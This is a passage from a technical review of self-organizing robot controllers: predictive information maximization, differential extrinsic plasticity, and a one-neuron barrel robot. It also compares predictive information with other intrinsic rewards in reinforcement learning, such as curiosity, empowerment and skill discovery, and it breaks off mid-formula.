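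Martius and colleagues go further and conclude that the exploration dynamics produce more complex behavior than *any* fixed controller. Their experiment can't support that, because there are infinitely many ways to set 289 connections, and some fixed settings might produce very complicated, even chaotic, movement.

The random baseline is also a weak comparison because it changes rapidly. Any smooth movement has a low dimension over a short enough period, since each joint moves almost in a straight line in that time. A fairer test would use random commands that change about as slowly as the humanoid's movements. If their dimension were still clearly higher than the TiPI robot's over the same chunk length, the difference would be due to coordination between the joints rather than to smoothness.

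Martius and colleagues argue from these results that their rule is a promising way around the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of possible movements as joints are added. The evidence partly supports this, because the humanoid uses a limited number of coordinated patterns rather than trying all combinations, and it doesn't get stuck in one of them. Testing whether it discovers new patterns faster than another method does would require counting distinct patterns per hour for both. The analysis also doesn't show that the patterns are useful for standing, walking or reaching.

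The researchers still had to choose settings for each robot. The update rate was 0.001 in the clustering runs, 0.0002 in the humanoid videos and 0.5 in the Armband recording. The forward model's learning rate was 0.005 in the clustering runs and 0.1 in the humanoid videos. These settings affect whether a pattern appears and how long it lasts, but they don't specify any movement.

### Stumpy, a physical robot

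Martius, Jahn and colleagues (2014) describe their study, *Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization*, as the first evaluation of the algorithm on a real robot. Two rotary joints swing and turn Stumpy's T-shaped upper body, and the moving weight makes the base rock, hop and travel. The researchers report that the sensor signals were very noisy and full of peaks, but that self-exploration still succeeded and produced various behaviors.

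Sudden peaks violate the rule's assumption of small, Gaussian prediction errors, but the robot still moved in an organized way. This suggests that the rule doesn't depend closely on the assumptions used to derive it.

Martius, Jahn and colleagues describe six videos of the robot Stumpy. In some, it travels in straight lines and curves, with large swings or small, quick ones. In another, it turns on the spot. It also rocks slowly from side to side, moving its upper body back toward the center shortly before it would tip over. This looks like balancing, though it often falls over in another video.

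Two of the Stumpy videos illustrate the theory of resonance described earlier. The researchers placed the robot in a wok, whose round bottom lets it rock and circle easily, and weighted the wok with books in one video and a solid weight in the other. In the video with the books, someone stops the circling by hand and the controller starts it again. In the video with the solid weight, a small rocking motion arises by itself and the controller amplifies it. The robot falls over after a minute, and when someone lifts it back up, it goes on circling. The linear theory predicts this behavior for a body with a latent rhythm, which here comes from a physical object instead of a pair of equations.

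In one demonstration, the researchers held Stumpy in the air after it had tipped over, and it stopped moving. Its movement therefore depended on contact with the ground, so the controller was not playing back a fixed rhythm. The researchers note that the robot might have started moving again if it had had time to adapt to being held. The same test would help determine whether the Armband has an independent rhythm, which remains an open question.

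Stumpy has only two motorized joints, so its behavior is not evidence about robots with many moving parts. Its body was also designed to hop and walk under very simple control, so a rule that merely kept the upper body swinging might make it travel. People also intervened repeatedly, lifting the robot after falls and once moving it to a new place, after which it began to travel with much larger swings. The videos show that these behaviors occurred, but not how often each one appears or whether random or rhythmic commands would have produced the same ones.

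The Stumpy experiment used a new body, so it did not repeat the earlier experiments. The publication list in *Information Theory and the Sensori-Motor Loop*, from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, includes work up to 2021, but no title after 2014 mentions predictive information. In 2015, Der and Martius published a different rule for self-organizing robots, differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP). Other researchers can download the code for the Armband and humanoid simulations, so they could repeat those runs and add the missing comparisons.

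## Does such behavior require maximizing anything?

Homeokinesis and predictive information (PI) maximization both derive their learning rules from a quantity. In *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, Der and Martius (2015) instead developed differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP) by modifying Hebb's rule for how connections between neurons change. They didn't derive DEP as a way to increase or decrease any measure. Robots using it still crawl, walk and turn wheels, and Der and Martius call the behavior "seemingly purposeful".

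### How DEP changes a controller

The controller is again a single layer of neurons, $a = \tanh(Cs+h)$. Ordinary Hebbian learning typically leads these robots to a fixed posture. Differential Hebbian learning multiplies the rates of change of a connection's input and output instead of their values. But if the motor commands are constant, their rate of change is zero and learning stops, even if someone is pushing the robot around.

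DEP replaces the change in the command with an estimate based on what the sensors register afterward:

1. **Measure.** The robot records the rate of change of its readings, $\dot s$, and their rate of change a moment later, $\dot s'$.
2. **Translate.** An inverse model, the matrix $M$, converts $\dot s'$ into the change in motor commands that would normally have caused it. If every joint has one motor and one matching sensor, $M$ can simply pass each sensor's change to the motor of the same joint.
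3. **Correlate.** The robot multiplies each translated change by each earlier sensor change and adds the products to a fading average:

$$\tau\dot C = M\dot s'\dot s^{\top} - C.$$

4. **Normalize.** It divides $C$ by its overall size and multiplies it by a gain $\kappa$.
5. **Act.** The controller applies the normalized $C$ to the readings themselves, not to their rates of change.

The time constant $\tau$ determines how quickly old movements fade from the average. It was between 0.4 and 4 seconds in these experiments.

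The inverse model is deliberately crude. If someone pushes the robot's arm, the model translates the resulting sensor changes into motor terms as if the motors had caused them, so the push affects the controller. The word "extrinsic" in the rule's name refers to such outside effects.

Because of the normalization, a slight tremor can produce connections as strong as those from a large swing. The gain then determines whether movements die out (a low $\kappa$), continue in an organized way, or become chaotic (a high $\kappa$). Normalizing the whole matrix at once, rather than each neuron's connections separately, can leave part of the body inactive, because the limbs that move most at first dominate the average.

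### An oscillation that maintains itself

Suppose a robot has two joints, and each reaches its commanded position in one step. Something sets them swinging in a four-step cycle, with joint 2 a quarter of a cycle behind joint 1.

| Step | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Change in reading 1 | Change in reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
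| 4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

To find the connection from sensor 1 to motor 2, multiply each change in reading 1 by the change in reading 2 one step later. The product is 0.01 every time. For the connection from sensor 2 to motor 1 it is always −0.01. The products for the connection from each sensor to its own motor alternate in sign and cancel. With each neuron normalized separately and a gain of 1.2, the controller becomes

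$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1.2 \\ 1.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This controller reproduces the movement that created it. Starting from readings of (0.1, 0), it commands (0, 0.12), then (−0.14, 0), then (0, −0.17). The swing grows until the tanh function limits it to 0.66 of the maximum. The larger swing has the same pattern of correlations, so $C$ no longer changes on average.

If joint 1 had instead started a quarter-cycle behind joint 2, both signs in $C$ would have been reversed and the robot would have kept up that movement. At a gain of 0.9, either oscillation would die out. The rule never scores an oscillation or compares it with another.

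Der and Martius give the general argument for an idealized two-dimensional oscillation of any frequency. They say the argument is more complicated for robots with many joints, and there they rely largely on observation.

### A humanoid and a hexapod

Der and Martius's simulated humanoid has 18 motorized joints and senses only their angles. It started just above the ground with every connection at zero, fell, and ended up face down. The impact produced the first sensor changes. Small movements grew into a swaying of the hips, followed by a long series of other patterns, and about four and a half minutes into the video the robot was crawling steadily forward. Der and Martius attribute the direction to the shape of the body, because the lower legs make it hard to crawl backward on hands and knees. This run also used changing offsets, which moved each neuron away from saturation.

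In another experiment, the humanoid sat on a stool with its hands attached to the cranks of a wheel. After some irregular movement, it turned the wheel continuously, but only if the wheel was heavy enough for its inertia to push back on the arms. Two humanoids with one crank each also came to turn a wheel together, although the wheel was their only connection.

The hexapod, modeled on a stick insect, needed more help. It has 18 motorized joints and a body that is almost symmetric from front to back, and in most runs it swayed or jumped on the spot. To make it walk, Der and Martius added 12 sensors that reported joint angles from 0.2 seconds earlier, and they wrote the inverse model by hand. In one version, neighboring legs on the same side were set to swing in opposite directions, and a walking gait appeared within seconds. After the front legs got stuck, the robot changed to the tripod gait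 common in insects. In a second version, legs on opposite sides were also set to alternate, and the tripod gait appeared directly. Both versions specified part of the coordination that later appeared, though not a complete gait.

They also compared DEP with differential Hebbian learning on the hexapod. Differential Hebbian learning couldn't start from zero connections, so after ten seconds they gave it the connections that DEP had developed. It still didn't sustain the movement, even after a strong push at 45 seconds. The DEP robot kept moving and changed its behavior after the push. This supports the claim that the outside effects in the rule matter, though the comparison has only one run per rule.

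When Der and Martius saved the hexapod's connections and later loaded them without further learning, the robot reproduced all the gaits it had shown. A hexapod walking with fixed connections isn't increasing anything through learning, even if the rule did so earlier. The Armband, by contrast, stops when its connections stop changing.

### A muscle-driven arm

Der and Martius (2017), in *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots*, tested DEP on a physical arm whose nine motors pull on tendons through springs. Each sensor value combines a tendon's length with the compression of its spring, so it registers outside forces as well as the motor's own movement. The controller also received each reading from half a second earlier. Der and Martius modified the rule slightly so that slow movements affected the connections as much as fast ones.

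When the experimenters hung a bottle from the arm on a string, the arm moved irregularly at first. After about half a minute, it swung the bottle in a circle, and the delay between the force on a muscle and its motor command became constant. When they shortened the string, the circling broke down immediately. The circling therefore depended on the pendulum, just as the Stumpy robot's rocking depended on the wok.

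They also attached a half-filled bottle directly to the arm, and the arm shook it roughly lengthwise, whether the bottle was horizontal or vertical. Der and Martius attribute this to the water hitting the ends of the bottle. *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (Der and Martius, 2016), an earlier account of the arm, reports that the movements were weaker and shorter-lived with only a little water. But less water also makes the bottle lighter. Testing a bottle with a solid filling of the same weight would separate the effect of the weight from that of the moving water.

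People and sensor wiring contributed to many of these behaviors:

| Behavior | What started or shaped it |
|---|---|
| Humanoid crawls | A fall to the ground, with no hand-written coordination |
| Humanoid turns a wheel | Hands fixed to the cranks; an outside torque could also start or reverse the turning |
| Hexapod walks | A hand-written inverse model and delayed sensors |
| Arm swings a hanging bottle | Its own occasional bursts of movement, with delayed sensors |
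| Arm turns a wheel in front of it | A push from the experimenter, with delayed sensors |
| Arm wipes a table with a brush | Guidance by hand in the recorded run, though the arm typically wiped without it |

The delayed sensors favor particular rhythms. In an oscillation with a period of one second, the reading from half a second ago is the opposite of the present one. The inverse model for the delayed sensors also has the opposite sign, so the delayed and current readings push the motors in the same direction. Changing the delay changes the frequency at which the arm turns the wheel.

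After someone moved the wiping arm by hand in a new pattern for 11 seconds and let go, the arm kept up the pattern for a few seconds and then drifted into other movements.

### How much of its space can DEP reach?

A body and its surroundings shape all these results, so Birrell, Abdulali and Iida (2022) studied the differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP) rule without either in *Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control*. They asked whether a higher-level system, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, could use DEP to produce movements on request.

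In the "short-circuited" version, two neurons feed their outputs back as their next inputs. Without outside effects, DEP reduces to differential Hebbian learning with fading and normalization. The outputs typically wander for a while, then circle or jump back and forth between two points. The rule therefore tends to produce oscillations even when there is no body to resonate with.

The researchers used the two outputs to set the joint angles of a simulated arm with two half-meter segments. The arm did not affect the neurons. To reach a target, a search program tried up to 4,096 starting values of $C$, running each for 20,000 steps, until the arm's tip came within 1 cm of the target. It succeeded in all 100 trials, which combined ten random starting positions with ten random targets, though one search needed 1,541 attempts.

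This result doesn't establish complete coverage, because the paper gives no percentage of the space reached and there were only ten different targets. If DEP could reach three-quarters of the space, ten random targets would all be reachable about 6% of the time. The test was also easy. The arm only had to pass through the target, not stop there, and each search could include about 82 million positions, while the arm's whole reach has only 10,000 times the area of a target. Random joint angles would very probably succeed too.

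The goal of a second test was to make circles of a given radius, and all 25 trials succeeded. The researchers turned the shoulder joint at a constant speed, which produces a circle whenever the elbow angle is constant, so DEP only had to supply the correct elbow angle.

Birrell and colleagues also corrected an earlier result. A 2018 study had mapped which starting outputs led to which oscillations and found large connected regions, but its code had accidentally reset $C$ to zero at the second step. Without the reset, the same oscillations appeared without the large connected regions.

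### A barrel with one neuron

DEP still changes many connections, but in *The Sensorimotor Loop as a Dynamical System*, Bulcsú Sándor, Claudius Gros and their colleagues at Goethe University Frankfurt produced locomotion and reversals with a single neuron whose connection strength is fixed.

Their simulated robot is a barrel with a radius of 1 m. A 1 kg ball slides along a rod across its diameter, and an actuator that works like a damped spring pulls the ball toward a target position. The neuron's only input is the ball's position $x$. Its output $y$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the target, with 0 at one end of the rod and 1 at the other:

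$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c(x-b)}}, \qquad \dot b = \varepsilon c(2y-1).$$

The feedback strength $c$ and the adaptation rate $\varepsilon$ are fixed, and only the threshold $b$ changes. When the output is above one half, the threshold rises and brings the output back down.

An off-center ball makes the barrel roll. Rolling tilts the rod, so gravity and the rotation move the ball, which changes the neuron's input. The neuron's new output moves the ball again, and with suitable settings this cycle replaces the energy lost to friction. For some of these settings, the ball comes to rest if the barrel isn't already rolling, so the robot needs a push to start.

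With $c = 1.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the same robot has at least three stable behaviors, each an attractor. It can stay in place while the ball moves up and down, roll with one ball oscillation per revolution, or roll with three. The starting conditions determine which behavior appears, and a strong enough push can switch the robot to another.

At a much lower adaptation rate, $\varepsilon = 0.017$, the barrel also reverses by itself, rolling back and forth indefinitely with an average velocity of zero. When the researchers raised the rate to 0.02 at second 45, the barrel began rolling steadily to the right. When they made the same change at second 53 of an otherwise identical run, it rolled to the left. The timing of the increase within the back-and-forth cycle determined the direction, which the increase itself did not specify.

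They then added a second rod at right angles to the first, with its own ball and neuron. The neurons exchange no signals, but the barrel's motion links them, and they settle into the constant time lag needed for steady rolling. They coordinate through the body, as in Zahedi and colleagues' robot chains, but here no rule refers to predictive information.

### What the behavior reveals about an objective

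Several behaviors that seemed characteristic of PI maximization have also appeared under other rules. The barrel reverses without hitting anything, as the wheel did under time-local predictive information (TiPI). The DEP arm picks up the rhythm of a hanging bottle. Such behavior is therefore weak evidence that a robot maximizes PI, or that its rule maximizes anything.

Measuring PI also wouldn't show whether a robot maximizes it. A regular oscillation has high PI whatever causes it, so a DEP robot moving in a steady rhythm would have high PI even though its rule doesn't use PI.

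The rules probably produce similar behavior because they share parts. Rewriting the barrel's neuron with the tanh function gives the one-neuron controller from the earlier sections, with a connection strength of $c/2$ and an offset $h = -cb/2$. The offset then changes as

$$\dot h = -\tfrac12\varepsilon c^2 \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{c}{2}x + h\right),$$

always against the neuron's current output. The TiPI rule changes its offset in the same direction, as did the rule for the crawling humanoid. DEP also resembles the TiPI rule in how it changes connections, because both multiply an earlier sensor signal by a later one that a model has translated back to the motors. Der and Martius describe the earlier rules as precursors of DEP, so the two are not independent discoveries.

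The similarity also has limits. Nobody in these studies ran the different rules on the same body and compared the recordings. Der and Martius say that PI maximization leads to higher-dimensional movement than DEP, so detailed measurements might reveal a difference that a video can't show. None of these DEP or barrel experiments reproduces the Armband's reversals at a wall.

### Fitting an objective afterward

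These rules might maximize something even if their designers didn't start from it. Der and Martius call the arm's controller a "generic drive" to increase the correlation between the velocities of its joints, but they don't show that this correlation rises toward a maximum. The controller builds its connections from correlations that have already occurred, and it never estimates how a change in those connections would affect the correlation between velocities.

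An exact fit is easy to construct. Before normalization, and with the current sensor changes held fixed, each DEP update moves $C$ in the direction that most quickly reduces

$$F = \tfrac12\left\|C - M\dot s'\dot s^{\top}\right\|^2,$$

the squared difference between the connections and the latest correlations. But $F$ is zero when the robot lies still with all its connections at zero. An objective that rest satisfies perfectly can't explain why the robot crawls.

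The barrel has a similar problem. Its threshold rule always moves the neuron's output toward one half, and the output settles there if the input is constant. If the objective is to keep the output at one half, the barrel rolls only because the output does not stay there. Sándor and colleagues mention that the threshold rule also has an information-theoretic motivation, but this concerns the distribution of the neuron's outputs, not predictive information.

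Such fits also have a general limit. A robot in a repeating cycle returns to the same state each time, including the state of its controller. A quantity that depends only on this state must also return to its old value, so it can't keep rising as the robot moves. It could measure how close the robot is to the cycle, which would help predict recovery from a push, but it wouldn't explain the motion around the cycle.

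A fitted objective would be informative if it predicted behavior in new conditions, such as the hexapod's gait after it loses a leg, and if rival objectives predicted different behavior. Formal tests of goal-directedness depend on such comparisons. Without such predictions, the fit only restates the rule, since one can always define a score that is highest when the robot follows its rule exactly. Even a successful fit wouldn't explain where DEP came from, whereas predictive information does explain the form of the TiPI rule, because Martius and colleagues derived the rule from it.

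Because the arm behaves in a humanlike way without curiosity or other "higher level concepts", Der and Martius suggest questioning whether such concepts are real in humans. The experiments show that a robot can shake a bottle without curiosity. But if similar behavior can have different causes, the arm's lack of curiosity is not evidence that people lack it.

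## How does predictive information differ from other intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action. It adjusts its policy, the rule that selects its actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Most rewards measure performance on a task, such as how far a robot walks. Researchers have proposed many intrinsic rewards, usually to make agents explore when task rewards are rare. Predictive information (PI) has a different mathematical form from a usual reward and favors different behavior from most other intrinsic rewards, although it looks like a natural candidate for one.

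### Scoring a transition or a whole behavior

A usual reward gives each transition a fixed score $r(s,a,s')$, where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The average reward per step is

$$J = \sum_{s,a,s'} p_\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s,a,s').$$

The policy $\pi$ affects how often each transition occurs, but not its score. One-step PI can also be written as an average over transitions:

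$$I(S;S') = \sum_{s,s'} p_\pi(s,s')\,\log_2\frac{p_\pi(s,s')}{p_\pi(s)\,p_\pi(s')}.$$

Here the logarithm takes the place of the score, and it also depends on the policy. For example, in the binary streams used earlier to introduce PI, the change from 0 to 1 scores 1 bit in strict alternation and zero among fair coin flips. In the stream that repeats its last value with probability 0.9, it scores −2.3 bits, because it is rarer there than it would be if successive values were independent. A fixed reward would give this change the same score in all three streams.

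Many intrinsic rewards also change over time. For example, a reward for prediction error shrinks as the forward model improves. But the agent can still calculate that reward from one transition and its current model, whereas predictive information also depends on how often the agent's policy produces each reading.

### Using a gradient, a reward or a plan

The rule that Martius and colleagues use for time-local predictive information (TiPI) follows an estimated slope, so their robots never calculate a PI reward.

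Zahedi and colleagues did use PI as a reward in their 2013 experiments. Their learner draws a random change to the controller, runs one episode with the change added and another with it subtracted, and moves the controller toward whichever version earned more. At the end of each episode, the program calculates PI from the recorded readings and adds it to the task reward. In one experiment an episode lasts 2,000 steps, so the learner gets a single PI value for 2,000 motor commands. (The effects on task learning were mixed.)

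The two methods can lead to different behavior even though both use PI. A learner that compares whole episodes tends to keep a controller that scores well, whereas the TiPI rule keeps changing the controller. For example, the wheel kept reversing under the TiPI rule, although a constant offset would have given it more long-run PI.

An agent with a model of its world can also calculate the PI it expects from a plan. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, put PI and several other objectives into this form. For each sequence of actions, their agent has a probability distribution over future sensor readings, states of the environment and the unknown parameters of its model. They define an intrinsic motivation as a function that turns this distribution and a sequence of actions into a number. The agent then takes the first action of the sequence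 with the highest number, or picks a sequence at random, with higher numbers making a sequence more likely to be picked.

For PI, a plan's score is the mutual information between the next $k$ readings and the $k$ readings after those, given the planned actions. This differs from the PI of a long recording. If the world is deterministic and the agent knows its own state, it already knows every reading that a plan will produce. The earlier readings then have no uncertainty to reduce, so every plan scores zero, including strict alternation.

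Uncertainty about the world can raise predictive information (PI). Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent doesn't know which. The first toss reveals the result of the second, so a plan to toss the coin twice has a PI of 1 bit. Once the agent has seen one toss, the same plan has a PI of zero, so PI in this form partly rewards learning.

Biehl and colleagues built the framework to study active inference, a theory in which perception and action both minimize a quantity called free energy. They conclude that the theory's method for choosing actions would, in principle, also work with PI or the other objectives.

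### Rewards for surprise and for learning

The simplest form of artificial curiosity rewards the forward model's prediction error,

$$r = \|s' - \hat s'\|^2.$$

An agent rewarded for prediction error visits unfamiliar places because they usually produce large errors. As its model improves, the errors shrink and the agent moves on. But if an outcome is random, the error never goes away. An agent in a maze with a television showing random static could get more reward by watching the screen than by exploring the maze. This is called the noisy-television problem.

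Jürgen Schmidhuber's early work already responded to this problem. According to *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, his first curious agent received more reward where its environment was less predictable. Because such an agent could fixate on what it would never learn to predict, his next paper rewarded learning progress instead:

$$r = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}},$$

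where $e$ is the model's error before and after an update. Static gives no lasting progress, since the error stays the same however long the agent watches. The difficulty is measurement. The errors themselves fluctuate, so an agent can mistake a lucky run of predictions for learning, or give up on something that it would learn slowly.

Information gain measures learning by the change in the agent's beliefs instead of the change in its errors. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, derive a version that an agent can calculate before it acts:

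$$G(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\; D\!\left(\hat p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \hat p\right).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the agent's current estimate of the outcome probabilities, and $\hat p_{\text{new}}$ is the estimate it would have after observing $s'$. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures, in bits, how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent calculates how much each possible outcome would change its estimate and averages the results.

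If an agent tries an action with two possible outcomes and initially considers every probability equally likely, its first observation raises its estimate for the observed outcome from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.08 bits. If the outcomes are evenly split after 98 tries, one more try moves the estimate only from 0.500 to 0.505, a gain of about 0.00007 bits. The agent therefore soon gains almost nothing from tossing a fair coin, although each toss is as unpredictable as ever.

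Little and Sommer tested this objective in three kinds of simulated worlds, with 200 worlds of each kind and up to 36 states per world. In worlds with random connections, random actions worked almost as well as any strategy could. In mazes, choosing the action with the highest immediate gain was no better than acting at random, but an agent that planned ten steps ahead learned much faster. The method assumes that the agent starts with accurate beliefs about what kind of world it is in. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of states, so using it on a body with many continuously moving joints would require an approximation.

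They didn't include PI in the comparison. They regard it as a drive for stimulation rather than for fast learning, which fits its formula because a regular oscillation keeps its PI long after the agent has learned to predict it.

### The four streams under different objectives

State-entropy maximization rewards variety alone. Its objective is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p_\pi(s)\log_2 p_\pi(s),$$

which is the diversity term of PI without the penalty for unpredictability. In practice, an agent can receive $-\log_2 p_\pi(s)$ as a reward for reaching state $s$, so rare states pay more. Like PI, this score depends on the policy, and a state becomes less valuable as the agent visits it more often.

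Equal coverage is not always the fastest way to learn. Little and Sommer tested a related strategy in which the agent counts its visits to each state and moves toward less visited ones. Agents using this strategy learned faster than agents acting randomly in mazes, but more slowly in the other two kinds of world.

The table's scores for the four binary streams are in bits. The residual error is the average surprise, where surprise is $-\log_2$ of the probability that a fully trained one-step predictor assigned to the next value.

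| Stream | One-step PI | State entropy | Residual prediction error | Learning progress after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent fair coin flips | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats its last value with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |

In every row, predictive information (PI) is the state entropy minus the residual prediction error. Prediction error is highest for the coin flips, so an agent rewarded for it would seek out random noise, which is known as the noisy-television problem. A reward for state entropy doesn't favor the alternation over the coin flips, because entropy is equally high for both. PI is zero for the coin flips, so a PI reward doesn't encourage the agent to seek out noise.

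Learning progress is zero everywhere once the predictor is trained, because it has nothing left to learn. During training, learning progress is closely related to PI. If a predictor has learned how often each value occurs and then learns how the next value depends on the current one, its average surprise falls from $H(S')$ to $H(S' \mid S)$, and the total improvement is exactly the one-step PI. A reward for learning progress gives the agent this amount once, while PI stays high for as long as the pattern continues, so a PI-maximizing agent could keep watching a metronome indefinitely.

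PI maximization can also reward a robot for copying noise with its movements, although observing noise alone gives no reward. For example, a robot might have a joint with two positions and a sensor that registers random static as 0 or 1. If the joint stays still, PI is zero. If the joint always moves to the position given by the last static value, the present reading predicts the joint's next position, and PI rises to 1 bit.

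*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to protect prediction-error curiosity from noise by measuring the error only in features that help predict the agent's own actions. This can filter out static that the agent doesn't influence. But if the agent has a remote control that switches a television to a random channel, the picture helps predict the agent's action, so the filter may let the noise through.

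### The dark room

An agent that minimizes prediction error has the opposite problem. It can minimize its error by sitting in a dark room where nothing changes, like the robots that do so by lying still. In the table, the constant and alternating streams both have zero residual error, but only the alternating one has any PI.

The problem also arises for active inference. In the framework of Biehl and colleagues, the intrinsic part of its objective is

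$$-H(S \mid E) + I(S;\Theta),$$

with both terms calculated for a given plan. $E$ stands for the states of the environment and $\Theta$ for the parameters of the agent's model. The first term is never above zero, and it reaches zero when each state of the environment produces a certain reading, as in a room that always looks black. The second term is information gain, which can draw the agent out of the room while it still has something to learn. Once it knows the world, no other place can score higher than the room. Many versions of active inference add a further term for readings that the designer wants the agent to have, which can make the dark room unattractive but is no longer purely intrinsic.

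### When the agent's own choices count as information

*An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, by Still and Precup, measures curiosity as $I(\{X,A\};X')$, the information that the agent's current state and action together carry about the next state. It extends Still's 2007 paper *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, which called for a world model and a policy with as much predictive power as possible for their complexity.

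Predictive information (PI) and Still and Precup's measure are the same in the robots of Martius and colleagues, whose sensor readings completely determine their motor commands, but they can differ when a policy includes random choices. In one of Still and Precup's examples, an agent has two states and can reliably stay in its current one or switch to the other. The best curious policy, which they call "clever random", chooses between these actions with equal probability. The current state alone then gives no information about the next one, so the one-step PI is zero. Still and Precup's measure also takes the action into account, which makes the next state certain, so its value is 1 bit.

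They combine curiosity with task reward and a penalty for complicated policies. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a)\exp\!\left[\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(D\big(p(X' \mid x,a)\,\|\,p(X')\big) + \alpha\,Q(x,a)\Big)\right].$$

$Q(x,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $x$, with later rewards counting for less. The divergence is a bonus for actions whose outcomes differ from the average outcome. The weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of task reward, and Still and Precup suggest that in a robot it could depend on battery charge. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the policy becomes deterministic but the bonus remains, so the agent can explore without choosing actions at random.

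The average outcome $p(X')$ depends on the policy, so the bonus changes whenever the policy does. The agent has to keep recalculating both until they are consistent, because it treats a property of the whole behavior as a bonus for single actions.

Another of their examples compares the two measures. In state 0, "stay" keeps the agent there and "flip" takes it to state 1. In state 1, both actions lead to each state with probability 1/2. Under their measure, the best policy stays in state 0 three-quarters of the time, which yields 0.58 bits. They report that maximizing $I(X;X')$ instead would make the agent always stay, which would be a dark-room problem for PI.

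That doesn't hold for PI averaged over a long run. An agent that always stays ends up in state 0 forever, where PI is zero. One that always flips in state 0 spends two-thirds of its time in state 1 and has a PI of 0.25 bits, the highest of any policy in this world. The discrepancy may come from changing the policy for only one step. If the current probabilities of the two states are held fixed, always staying and always flipping give equal PI at that step, and the difference appears only later.

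### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can send to its later sensors. For a sequence of $n$ actions $A^n$ taken in state $s$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n} \mid s).$$

The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it usually does. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. On a grid where a robot can stay or move in four directions, one-step empowerment in the open is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying, so there are only three outcomes and empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits.

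An action adds to empowerment only if it has an effect that the agent can sense. In Chen and Prokopenko's example, a box adds nothing to a robot's empowerment if the robot can push it but can't sense where it is, or can see it but can't move it. Random static that the agent can't control also adds nothing.

Unlike PI, empowerment can serve as a fixed reward for reaching a state, as long as the agent's body and world don't change. But it rewards options that the agent may never use. The grid robot could move to an open spot and stay there, with all its options available and its PI at zero. Empowerment is also hard to compute, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with $n$. Several groups have used neural networks to approximate it.

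Chen and Prokopenko's 2025 primer compares PI, empowerment and the intrinsic part of free energy in the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Their version is a 50 by 50 grid of sites that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. Chen and Prokopenko treat each site as an agent that senses how well it aligns with its four neighbors and either flips or doesn't. The sites don't learn. The researchers set how strongly neighbors were coupled, let the grid settle, and calculated each measure.

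Empowerment was highest when coupling was strong and almost all sites pointed the same way. A site in such a grid rarely flips, but its reading would change sharply if it did. The free-energy measure was also highest under strong coupling, where a site's surroundings are a good guide to the whole grid. PI was close to zero there. An ordered, unchanging grid can therefore be the best outcome under empowerment and the free-energy measure but nearly the worst under PI.

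The coupling that maximized PI depended on the rule the simulation used for flipping sites. PI peaked near the critical point between order and disorder under one standard rule, but was highest as the coupling approached zero under another. With almost no coupling, this second rule makes a selected site flip nearly every time, and each flip reverses its reading. Much of the high PI therefore comes from simple alternation, although Chen and Prokopenko describe the sites' behavior there as exploratory.

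### Skill discovery

Empowerment concerns single actions or short sequences. Skill-discovery methods apply a similar idea to whole behaviors that the agent can later repeat on command.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced one such method, DIAYN, in *Diversity Is All You Need* (2019). At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill number $z$ and passes it to its policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to identify the skill from the states that the agent visits. The reward is

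$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill. With four equally likely skills, the reward is 2 bits if the discriminator is certain and right, and zero if it can only guess. On average, maximizing this reward increases $I(S;Z)$, the information that states carry about skills. DIAYN also rewards random actions within each skill, so that the skills spread out. Even so, skills can be easy to tell apart without being useful. Four slightly different ways of lying on the ground could earn the full 2 bits.

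DADS, from *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2020), rewards skills with predictable effects. Its objective is

$$I(S';Z \mid S) = H(S' \mid S) - H(S' \mid S,Z).$$

This objective has the same structure as PI. From a given state, the next state should vary between skills but be predictable once the skill is known. The agent learns a model that predicts each skill's effects, and a planner can then combine skills to reach a target. As with DIAYN, the results depend on which features of the state the designer includes, and with joint angles alone, the agent has no direct incentive to travel.

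The PI robots have nothing like the skill number. The humanoid with TiPI went through many coordinated patterns, but it had no command to bring any of them back.

### Objectives in recent work

Researchers are currently studying several of these objectives. Besides the 2025 primer, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) is about a form of learning progress in which the agent gets better at compressing its data.

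Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed the maximum occupancy principle in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024). Each step earns

$$r = -\alpha\ln\pi(a \mid s) - \beta\ln p(s' \mid s,a),$$

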